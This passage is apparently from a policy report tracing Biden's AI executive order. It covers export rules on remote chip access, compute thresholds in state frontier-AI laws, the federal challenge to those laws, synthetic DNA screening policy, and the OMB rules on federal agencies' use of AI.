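The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent chips in a third country even if shipping those chips to it would have required a license.

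The bureau narrowed that gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on chip sales, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work.

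An exporter now needs a license to supply advanced chips if it knows a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there, and chips that a data center first used for other customers. Data centers that already served such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license to continue.

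"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This export-control measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. Biden's cluster threshold was about 66 times higher, based on the chip's 8-bit speed without sparsity. At 40 percent use, 760 H100s would need more than five years to perform 10^26 operations. The new rule therefore covers much ordinary commercial work as well as the training of the largest models.

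| | Biden's cloud provisions | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Emergency economic powers | Export controls |
| Who must act | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Exporters and later holders of advanced chips |
| Whose use counts | Any foreign customer | Companies based in China, Macau or other embargoed countries, or owned from there |
| Trigger for action on AI | A training run of more than 10^26 operations on a very large cluster | Access to roughly 760 H100s or the equivalent, for any purpose |
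| Result | A report to Commerce | A license requirement |

The new rule is much stricter than Biden's 2024 proposal, but it seems to miss some transactions the proposal covered. The bureau says the rule targets data centers in third countries, so it may not cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, because those chips have not been exported. Such rentals were a main concern of the proposal.

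National security specialists had worried about rented chips well before 2023, and the November rule gives them more than they got from Biden. But the rule shows little about the order's influence, because it follows from the chip restrictions of 2022. Officials trying to enforce those restrictions would have had to deal with rentals eventually, even if Biden had signed nothing on AI.

The rule also formally ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip licenses that Commerce had issued in Biden's last days and that the Trump administration had refused to enforce since May 2025. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* noted that the Diffusion Rule would have restricted exports of some model weights, again using a computing threshold (10^26 operations).

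### The threshold in California and New York

California adopted the threshold in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", the same technical phrase that Biden's order used. Legislators could have written "computational operations", which means much the same, so they almost certainly took the definition from the order or from an earlier bill that had borrowed it, such as SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

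SB 53 goes further than the order in some respects. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. They must also send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries are the closest equivalent to the confidential reports required by Biden's order. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the same office, usually within 15 days.

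The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 used the same figure, along with a training cost of more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and takes effect in January 2027.

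Existential-risk organizations had more success in California than in Washington. The youth group Encode, an ally of the Future of Life Institute, co-sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before Newsom signed it. This law too gave them only part of what they had wanted, because it requires neither a license nor an outside audit.

Neither state requires owners to report their computing clusters or developers to announce large training runs in advance. Those were the parts of section 4.2 from which officials would have learned where the next powerful model was likely to come from. A state would also have trouble collecting that information about companies that do no business there.

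The states kept the computing threshold, while the federal government now chooses models another way. Under Trump's order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency uses the classified cyber tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models", according to Pillsbury (2026). This method avoids the main weakness of a computing threshold, but officials can use it only once a model exists to test, and developers take part voluntarily.

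### The federal challenge to state laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wanted a single "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of 50 state ones. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order uses lawsuits, federal money and federal regulators against state AI laws.

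Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026) describes Trump's effort against state AI laws as a combination of litigation and regulatory steps. Trump told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge these laws in court. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that force AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. States with listed laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband program. The Federal Communications Commission would then consider a national reporting standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission would explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

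The disclosure clause and the possible national standard are the most direct threats to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which are mainly disclosure laws. The free-speech argument has some force, since a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define hate speech and disinformation. But courts are generally more tolerant of laws that require companies to disclose plain facts about a product, and an incident report is closer to a plain fact than a company's views on hate speech are.

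The task force can also argue that the laws interfere with interstate commerce, since they affect companies everywhere. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork from pigs raised in other states. It is also doubtful that the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, has the power to set rules for AI developers.

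The administration was slow to carry out most of this. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) reported that the Justice Department set up the task force with a memo dated 9 January 2026. In February, Representatives Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York asked Commerce to put their own states' AI laws on the list, including the RAISE Act. The list was due on 11 March, but Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that it had not appeared. It was still missing in June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which found that only the Justice Department had met its deadline.

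That delay held up other parts of the plan, because the broadband penalty applies to states on the list and the Federal Communications Commission's 90 days begin only when Commerce publishes the list. The Justice Department did not have to wait, and by June it had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. That case does not directly concern SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

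Congress could settle the matter more reliably. In June 2026 a House Republican and a House Democrat released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". If it passed in that form, California and New York would probably have to suspend much of their frontier AI laws, but developers would have a disclosure duty that a new president could not revoke by executive order.

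## Screening of synthetic DNA orders

In section 4.4(b), Biden tried to make it harder to buy the genetic parts of a dangerous pathogen from companies that make DNA to order. The idea had support in both parties. Commerce never finished its two rules on computing, but this section led to a policy that the Trump administration rewrote and made stricter. Three years after the order, however, laboratories were still waiting for a settled rule on where they could buy DNA.

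### The concern and the remedy

A biologist can send a company a DNA sequence as a computer file and get the molecule back by mail. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus chemically, which showed that someone might build a virus without a sample. Private companies took the first precautions, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

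AI made the concern more pressing, because a model might give an untrained person knowledge that used to take years to acquire. A model can't supply the DNA, though, so the sale gives someone else a chance to notice a problem. Biden ordered two studies of this risk. The Department of Homeland Security published one in June 2024, and the National Academies published the other in March 2025, after the revocation. The academies found that AI tools could design simple things such as toxins but not a new virus. That finding was soon outdated, because researchers announced in September 2025 that they had used AI to design working viruses, which infect only bacteria.

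Suppliers screen orders with software that compares the requested DNA with "sequences of concern", which are associated with dangerous pathogens or toxins. They also check who the buyer is and, if the software flags the order, whether the buyer has a legitimate reason for it. A match is weak evidence of misuse by itself, since vaccine researchers need some of the same material. DNA made on a benchtop synthesizer in the buyer's own laboratory is harder to screen because no supplier receives each request.

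### Who had asked for screening

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) recommended screening synthetic DNA orders in 2010. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of suppliers, published a more detailed protocol the same year. In early 2023 no government required screening, according to *Safety by design*. HHS had begun reviewing its advice in August 2020, during Trump's first term. It issued the final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, on 13 October 2023, 17 days before Biden signed the executive order.

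Suppliers that skipped screening saved money. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* pointed out that those that did screen kept separate lists of dangerous sequences, so a customer could try several companies, hoping one would not flag the order. The paper describes the Common Mechanism, a shared screening tool. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, led the tool's development. NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security were among the main institutes pressing for wider screening, and Open Philanthropy had funded biosecurity work at both.

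Some advocates wanted a legal mandate. Alstott asked senators to require checks on both sequences and customers. In July 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo, both Democrats, introduced a bill that would have required HHS to write binding rules for suppliers. The suppliers' position at that time is harder to establish. They had built the voluntary system, but those that paid for screening had an obvious interest in making their competitors screen too. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that major American suppliers have since endorsed legislation covering the whole US market.

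RAND staff advised on section 4, but the fact that the order covers DNA screening is weak evidence of their influence. HHS already had a finished document on the subject, and Biden told his science office to draw on existing government guidance. He also added a financial penalty for ignoring that guidance, but no public account identifies who proposed the penalty.

### The funding condition

Biden gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 180 days to write a framework that would "encourage" suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. The framework had to include criteria for identifying dangerous sequences and standard ways to verify that screening worked. NIST was to work with industry on technical specifications, the security of sequence databases and methods of certifying compliance, for suppliers' "possible use". The Department of Homeland Security had to design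 stress tests of the screening system and report the results each year.

None of this bound suppliers, but the executive order gave the framework force through research funding. It told every agency that funds life-sciences research to require, within 180 days of the framework's release, that the researchers it funded buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework.

Biden needed no new statute to require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders, because agencies could already set conditions on their grants. The requirement applied to researchers, but it also put commercial pressure on suppliers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that roughly three-quarters of US customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funding, so a company that refused to screen would have risked losing most of its American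 market.

The condition did not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, or to suppliers that served only them. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The more serious gap is that someone planning an attack is unlikely to apply for a federal grant, so the condition protects against them only if suppliers screen all their customers. Many suppliers probably would, since they would need the software anyway, but Biden's order did not require it.

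### Whether the requirement was in force

OSTP released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024, two days after the deadline, and presented it as a way to manage AI's risks while gaining its benefits in biology. In the first stage, suppliers had to screen orders in stretches of 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. They could choose their own software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), and they vouched for their own compliance. One supplier, Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, attests on its *Sequence Screening* web page that it complies and promises an update if it stops.

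OSTP planned a stricter second stage for 13 October 2026, three years after the HHS guidance. Suppliers would then have had to screen stretches of 50 nucleotides, check for more kinds of harmful sequences and look for short pieces that a buyer could assemble into a dangerous sequence.

Laboratories were originally to start complying with the framework on 26 October 2024, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2024). OSTP revised the framework that September and moved the start to 26 April 2025. Trump had revoked Biden's order by then, but the framework was a separate document and nobody had withdrawn it.

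Nine days after the new start date, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. His main target was "gain-of-function" research, which can make pathogens more dangerous and which many Republicans connected with the origin of COVID-19. He also gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. His order kept the funding condition and called for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, using the same three adjectives as Biden's order in the same sequence. This is very strong evidence that Trump's drafters worked from the 2023 text or from the framework based on it. In July 2025, the AI Action Plan repeated the funding condition and recommended enforcing it instead of relying on suppliers' assurances.

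OSTP missed its deadline by 15 months, and accounts differ on whether the old requirement still applied in the meantime. Epstein and colleagues wrote that Trump's order had "countermanded" it, whereas *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* treats the framework as in force until its revision. The official notice, on the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page run by ASPR, the HHS preparedness office, says only that agencies will revise or replace the framework. In 2026, *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* still described the government's guidelines as voluntary.

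An instruction to revise a rule does not normally repeal it, so the framework probably remained formally valid. But laboratories had little reason to expect penalties under a rule that the White House had promised to replace.

| Date | Event | Did federally funded laboratories have to buy from suppliers that screen? |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2024 | OSTP releases the framework | Not yet |
| 26 October 2024 | Original start date | No, after the postponement |
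| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Not yet; the framework remains |
| 26 April 2025 | New start date | Yes, on paper |
| 5 May 2025 | Trump orders a revision or replacement | Unclear; enforcement unlikely |
| 13 October 2026 | Planned start of the second stage | Unclear; the replacement is 14 months late |
| 5 November 2026 | The White House issues a new policy | Not yet under the new policy |
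| October 2027 | The new policy is due to apply in full | Yes, if the administration keeps to its schedule |

### The November 2026 policy

The *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* keeps Biden's basic method of placing a condition on federal research money but changes most of the rest. HHS will publish a list of approved suppliers with help from the Agriculture Department, according to CITI Program's guide for research institutions, also titled *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

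| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a supplier screens | Its own attestation | Screening through a NIST-verified service; a public list of approved suppliers |
| Length screened | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screening services also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |
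| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified service has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding and their suppliers | The same |

NTI reports that a laboratory can lose its funding immediately for a violation and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, its main law against fraud by people it pays.

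Drew Endy of Stanford University told Science magazine that the change from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy, but warned that people could get around the 50-nucleotide minimum by dividing their orders among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed to the benchtop machines already in laboratories, which the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or exchange. She also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in a pandemic of any origin.

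Whether the policy starts on time may depend on NIST's workload. The agency has to write the standards, verify the screening services, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the system by trying to get past it. The policy makes those duties "subject to the availability of funding", and 王 quotes Endy as saying that the funding is uncertain. A delay at NIST would probably delay everything else, since suppliers can't use a verified service until NIST has verified one.

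### Support in both parties, but no statute

Support for DNA screening was never limited to Democrats or to concerns about AI. Trump could present it as a defense against bioweapons and careless laboratories, without the language on equity or disinformation that Republicans disliked in Biden's order. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, credit shared national security concerns, industry support and several biosecurity incidents.

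Industry support is partly self-interested, since companies that already pay for screening gain if their competitors have to pay too. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, published on the website of AEI, a conservative think tank, presents this as an advantage, arguing that firms that refuse to comply would lose access to the world's largest market. Mehta and Hopkins list regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit, among the risks. A requirement that only a few large suppliers could afford would be a sign of capture.

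AI companies joined the campaign in June 2026. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress for mandatory screening, alongside Nobel laureates and leaders of DNA manufacturers, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). FAI, a right-leaning think tank, helped organize the letter. Three weeks later Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, wrote to Trump's science adviser about the risks of DNA synthesis and quoted the letter's warning that "knowledge barriers" to biological weapons may erode (Ossoff, 2026). Signing was probably easier for the AI companies because other firms would have to do the screening.

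Only Congress can extend the requirement to every supplier. Trump's May 2025 order called for legislative proposals within 180 days. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged OSTP to involve Congress sooner. The group also wanted lawmakers to write the funding condition into statute, which would protect it from the next president.

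Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, were pending in November 2026. The House bill was introduced only on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse unless this Congress passes them before it ends on 3 January 2027. NTI wants sponsors to combine them into one bill for the next Congress and to give the Commerce Department one year to write rules for all suppliers that sell to US and foreign customers.

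The biosecurity groups are still far from achieving their larger aims. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) reported in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without saying so. The US policy gives a foreign supplier a reason to start screening only if it wants to sell to laboratories with US federal funding.

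## Rules for the government's own use of AI

Biden had direct power over the government's own use of AI, because federal agencies must follow OMB's instructions and he could tell OMB what to cover. Civil rights groups spent the summer of 2023 asking him to use that power, and in March 2024 OMB issued binding safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety. In April 2025, Trump's OMB replaced them with rules that kept most of the general safeguards but cut most of those on discrimination, one of the groups' main concerns.

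### The campaign for a binding Blueprint

Under the Blueprint's five principles, automated systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, and should protect people's data. People should also know when a system is helping to decide something about them, and be able to turn to a human instead. The White House had described the document as a voluntary guide.

On 3 August 2023, about two weeks after the White House announced it was preparing an order, the Center for American Progress (2023) and eight other groups asked Biden and Harris to make the Blueprint binding. The center is a think tank close to the Democratic Party. Its co-signers included the Leadership Conference, the NAACP and the Center for Democracy & Technology. The groups wanted agencies to stop using any system that did not meet the Blueprint's principles. They sent copies of the letter to Zients, Reed, Prabhakar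 and OMB's director, Shalanda Young, so it went to the main offices working on the order.

The ACLU wrote to Harris on the same day. In *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023), it asked for the principles to cover police and intelligence agencies, state and local programs with federal funding, and private companies. It cited five known cases in which police had wrongly arrested and jailed Black men after relying on faulty facial recognition matches. It also pointed out that a 2020 law already required OMB to write a policy on agencies' use of AI.

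On 5 September the Center for American Progress (2023) sent a second letter, this time with more than 60 groups, including the Service Employees International Union and two other large unions. The signatories warned that they "would not consider it sufficient" for Biden merely to include the Blueprint in OMB's coming guidance. They wanted the order itself to make the Blueprint binding.

Five senators and eleven representatives, all Democrats, supported the groups in an 11 October letter from Senator Markey's office (2023). They were more cautious about the police and national security, noting that the Blueprint had not applied in those fields and asking Biden to extend it there "wherever possible".

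Business groups objected to making the Blueprint binding. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce told Axios that doing so "would not be helpful to U.S. competitiveness" and would contradict the White House's earlier description of it as voluntary. The Chamber also said that the requirements would be burdensome and hard to enforce without guidance on how to carry them out. The complaint about guidance was partly an argument for a detailed OMB memorandum, which agencies eventually received.

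### What the August letter obtained

Section 10.1(b)(iv) of the order required OMB to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. These were to include, "where appropriate", practices drawn from OSTP's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's risk framework: consulting the public, checking the quality of data, looking for discrimination and reducing it, giving notice that AI was in use, monitoring it, and letting people ask a human to reconsider a decision against them.

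OMB thus drew its rules partly from the Blueprint, which did not itself become a rule. The order's list does not mention limits on data collection or opting out of an automated system, although OMB later added an opt-out. The table compares the August letter's main demands with the order and the memorandum that followed.

| Demand | Result | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Bind federal agencies to the Blueprint | Mostly met | Required practices drew on it, but only for AI that affects rights or safety |
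| Bind contractors | Partly met | The rules covered AI that contractors supplied to agencies or ran for them, but not AI in the contractors' other business |
| Bind recipients of grants | Not met | OMB encouraged agencies to consider the practices when setting grant criteria |
| No exemption for police | Met for most federal police work | State and local police who bought AI with federal grants were not covered |
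| No exemption for national security | Not met | Section 10.1(i) excluded national security systems |
| A body such as a White House AI council | Met | Section 12 created one, and section 10.1(a) added a council of agencies under OMB |
| Fuller public inventories of agencies' AI | Mostly met | Agencies had to report more about risks, in plain language |
| Standards to minimize data collection | Not met | The order instead called for work on purchased data, privacy assessments and privacy technology |
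| Agency plans in 90 days, full compliance in a year | Met late | Plans were due after almost 11 months and compliance after 13 |

This is a good result compared with what the other coalitions obtained, but it is weaker evidence of the groups' influence, because the August letter mentions that the White House had announced the OMB guidance in May, before the campaign began. OMB published a full draft on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. Officials must have written most of it before the signing, so section 10.1 may partly describe a document that already existed.

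The campaign could still have affected how closely the order tied the rules to the Blueprint, or whether the practices were mandatory. The public record doesn't settle either point. Biden left the details to OMB, which was close to the approach the September signatories had called insufficient. But he also told OMB to make the practices mandatory, which was a good part of what they had wanted from a presidential order.

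### How the March 2024 memorandum worked

OMB received 208 written submissions on its draft, according to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). Young issued the final memorandum, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, the last of the 150 days Biden's order had allowed.

*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) applies its strictest rules to two kinds of AI. AI is "rights-impacting" if it is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's civil rights, opportunities or access to services. It is "safety-impacting" if it is a principal basis for decisions, or directly produces actions, that could significantly affect human life, the environment, infrastructure or strategic assets. The memorandum also listed 28 sets of purposes that agencies had to presume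 were covered, from controlling dams and electrical grids to screening tenants and identifying criminal suspects. It did not cover private landlords and employers, who got separate guidance.

The rules covered both existing and new AI systems, however simple. They also covered independent regulators, which the order's definition of "agency" had excluded. Young could include them because the memorandum was based on statutes that define the term more broadly.

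Nine minimum practices applied to both kinds of AI, and six more applied only to rights-impacting AI. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to put them in place or stop using the system. There were three main ways around this:

- An agency could ask OMB, before 15 October 2024, for a single extension of up to a year.
- An agency's chief AI officer, a post that every agency had to fill within 60 days, could waive a practice. The officer had to find in writing that following it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".
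- The same officer could find, after a documented risk assessment, that a system on the presumed list did not actually meet the definition.

Agencies had to report waivers and findings of the last kind to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of each where the law allowed. The memorandum did not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies did not have to follow the minimum practices for their other systems. Agencies could also skip the practices while only evaluating a product they might buy or testing whether a system complied.

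### A benefits-fraud system, step by step

An agency that pays disability benefits might buy software that scores claims for likely fraud, then suspend payment when a score is high. The lawmakers had warned in their October letter that algorithms had wrongly flagged people for fraud, causing them to lose government help they badly needed.

Detecting fraud in government services was on Young's list, so the agency would have had to presume that the software was rights-impacting. The agency's chief AI officer might have been able to rebut that presumption if the score only helped investigators decide which files to open first. But in this example a high score stops the payment, so the score is a principal basis for the decision and the presumption would have held.

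The agency would then have written an impact assessment covering the software's purpose, its expected benefit, the quality of its data and whom its mistakes might harm. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the software. The agency would next have tested it in realistic conditions. If the supplier refused to share its code, the agency could have submitted sample claims and studied the scores. An official who had not helped develop the software would have reviewed the results.

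A hypothetical example shows why the test matters. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the software catches 90 of them. If it also flags 5 percent of the 9,900 honest claims, it wrongly accuses 495 people. About 85 percent of the people it flags are then innocent, even though a vendor could accurately advertise that it catches 90 percent of fraud.

Because the software was rights-impacting, the agency would also have had to seek views from affected communities and compare the software's errors across groups, such as older and younger claimants. If it found unlawful discrimination and could not adequately reduce the risk, it would have had to stop using the software for decisions. Young added that an agency did not need to consult the target of a fraud investigation but should decide when to consult outside experts or civil society groups.

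An agency had to tell a claimant who lost a payment if AI had contributed to the decision, though it could delay the notice during an active investigation. The notice had to include the agency's contact details and explain any right of appeal. A person then had to reconsider the case where practicable. Claimants could not demand that a person screen their claims from the start, because systems used solely against fraud were exempt from the opt-out rule.

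Once the software was running, the agency had to monitor it, train the staff who used it and review it at least once a year. Enforcement depended on OMB and the agency itself, because the memorandum, like the order, gave claimants no right to sue.

### What Trump's OMB kept and cut

On 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline in Executive Order 14179, Trump's OMB director, Russell Vought, replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The government's chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, said in a White House statement (2025) that agencies had fallen behind on AI largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The new memorandum's opening pages are mostly about speed and innovation, but its appendix contains rules similar to those in M-24-10.

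| Subject | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered by the safeguards | A principal basis for decisions affecting rights or safety | The same test, with one category called "high-impact AI" |
| Purposes presumed to qualify | 28 entries | 15 entries |
| Who can take a use off the presumed list | Only the chief AI officer, after a risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
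| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Impact assessment | Required | Required, with costs and a signature from the person accepting the risk |
| Independent review | Required | Required |
| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review at least yearly | Ongoing, with "periodic" human review where feasible |
| Staff training and human oversight | Required | Required |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required "when appropriate" |
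| Comparing errors across groups and reducing disparities | Required if rights-impacting | No separate requirement |
| Consulting affected communities | Required if rights-impacting | A way for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate |
| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Required if rights-impacting | Removed |
| Opting out in favor of a human | Required if rights-impacting, where practicable | Removed, except in pilots where possible |
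| Waivers | Chief AI officer, in writing | The same test in the same words |
| Small, short pilot programs | No general exemption | Exempt with the chief AI officer's approval |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

Under Vought's version of the rules, an impact assessment must still describe any data about legally protected groups and any plans to reduce harm such as unlawful discrimination. But Young had also told agencies to look for disparities and reduce those that caused "harmful bias", a term that covers more than unlawful discrimination. An agency can comply with Vought's version without measuring whether its software makes more mistakes about one group than another.

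The list of uses presumed to be high-impact also became shorter in ways that matter to the civil rights groups. It no longer includes detecting emotions, monitoring students or making recommendations about child custody, and its entry on employment now covers only federal jobs. The removed uses can still count as high-impact if they meet the general definition, but agencies no longer have to presume that they do.

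The fraud software would still be on the list. The agency would still have to assess it, test it and offer an appeal when appropriate. But it would not have to tell the claimant that software had flagged the claim, and a claimant who doesn't know this is unlikely to challenge the score.

Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists makes a similar comparison in *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026). The test for a waiver is word for word the same in both documents, so she seems to be mistaken in arguing that the new waiver standard is more permissive. The new document instead loosens the rules for deciding that a system is not high-impact, which exempts the system from every minimum practice. That decision now requires less evidence and a less senior official.

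The 2024 practices had been mandatory for only four months when Vought rescinded them and gave agencies another year to document compliance with his own. During that year, an agency could run a system that decided people's benefits without having completed either set of safeguards.

### Whether the statutes explain the survival

Much of this policy rests on laws that Trump could not revoke. The AI in Government Act, which he signed in December 2020, required OMB to issue a memorandum on agencies' use of AI, and Vought cited that requirement in a footnote to his memorandum. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires annual inventories. Vought also cited Trump's first-term Executive Order 13960, which set principles for trustworthy AI in government. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* traces the policy's origins partly to two of Trump's first-term orders.

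These laws explain why there is still a memorandum, why agencies still publish inventories and why independent regulators are still covered. They do much less to explain which safeguards survived. In the passage the ACLU quoted, the 2020 act calls for "best practices for identifying, assessing, and mitigating any discriminatory impact or bias". If the act had determined the memorandum's contents, the rules on discrimination should have been the safest part, but Vought cut them more than any other part. He kept pre-deployment tests and human appeals, which the act does not list.

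The act also had little effect by itself. It gave OMB 270 days to issue the memorandum, until September 2021, but OMB didn't issue it until March 2024. Langevin cites researchers who could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions required under the main federal AI laws and orders, and who found that almost half of agencies had not published their inventories. Biden's order probably did a lot to turn a neglected duty into detailed rules.

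Political agreement better explains the contents. Officials of both parties can support checking that software works before an agency relies on it, and even Chilson, a leading critic of the order, had thought the work on the government's own AI could be productive. The Trump administration was openly hostile to "equity" as a goal, and it removed most of the parts of M-24-10 that used that language. Agencies had also spent a year building review procedures, so keeping the general structure took less work than starting again. The order helped partly through its timing, because Trump's officials inherited a working system they could edit.

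### Compliance since the April 2026 deadline

Federal agencies' compliance plans were due by 30 September 2025, but the trade publication FedScoop could find only about 20 when it looked. The plans differed on waivers. The National Archives would grant them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. The Labor Department expected to grant none, Langevin found, and a small agency that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., was still working out its procedure.

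Federal use of AI was growing at the same time. FedScoop found that most of the roughly 40 agencies in the 2025 inventories reported more uses than a year earlier, although most uses were still pilots or in preparation. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that a few large agencies account for much of the total. Whether the rules work therefore depends heavily on those agencies.

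The practices were due on 3 April 2026. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies that month and compared their answers with the published inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in every compliance field for 90 high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | Reported one high-impact use and said it had paused or ended anything that fell short |
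| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed no finished independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Had not finished the practices for its one deployed high-impact use; reclassified a records system as not high-impact |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
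| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce | Posted no updated inventory and did not answer |

The Department of Veterans Affairs has the best record here. Its systems include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. A completed form gives outsiders something to check, but it doesn't show how good the testing was.

The missing departments are more worrying, because Homeland Security and Justice do much of the federal police and immigration work that the civil rights groups had insisted on covering. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match their faces against a database. The department had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, which may explain some of the delay. Darrell West of Brookings did not accept that as an excuse, because agencies had known about the deadline for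 a year.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report their waivers, but FedScoop found that very few agencies were using any. One was the Energy Department, which had waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it probably didn't need the waiver.

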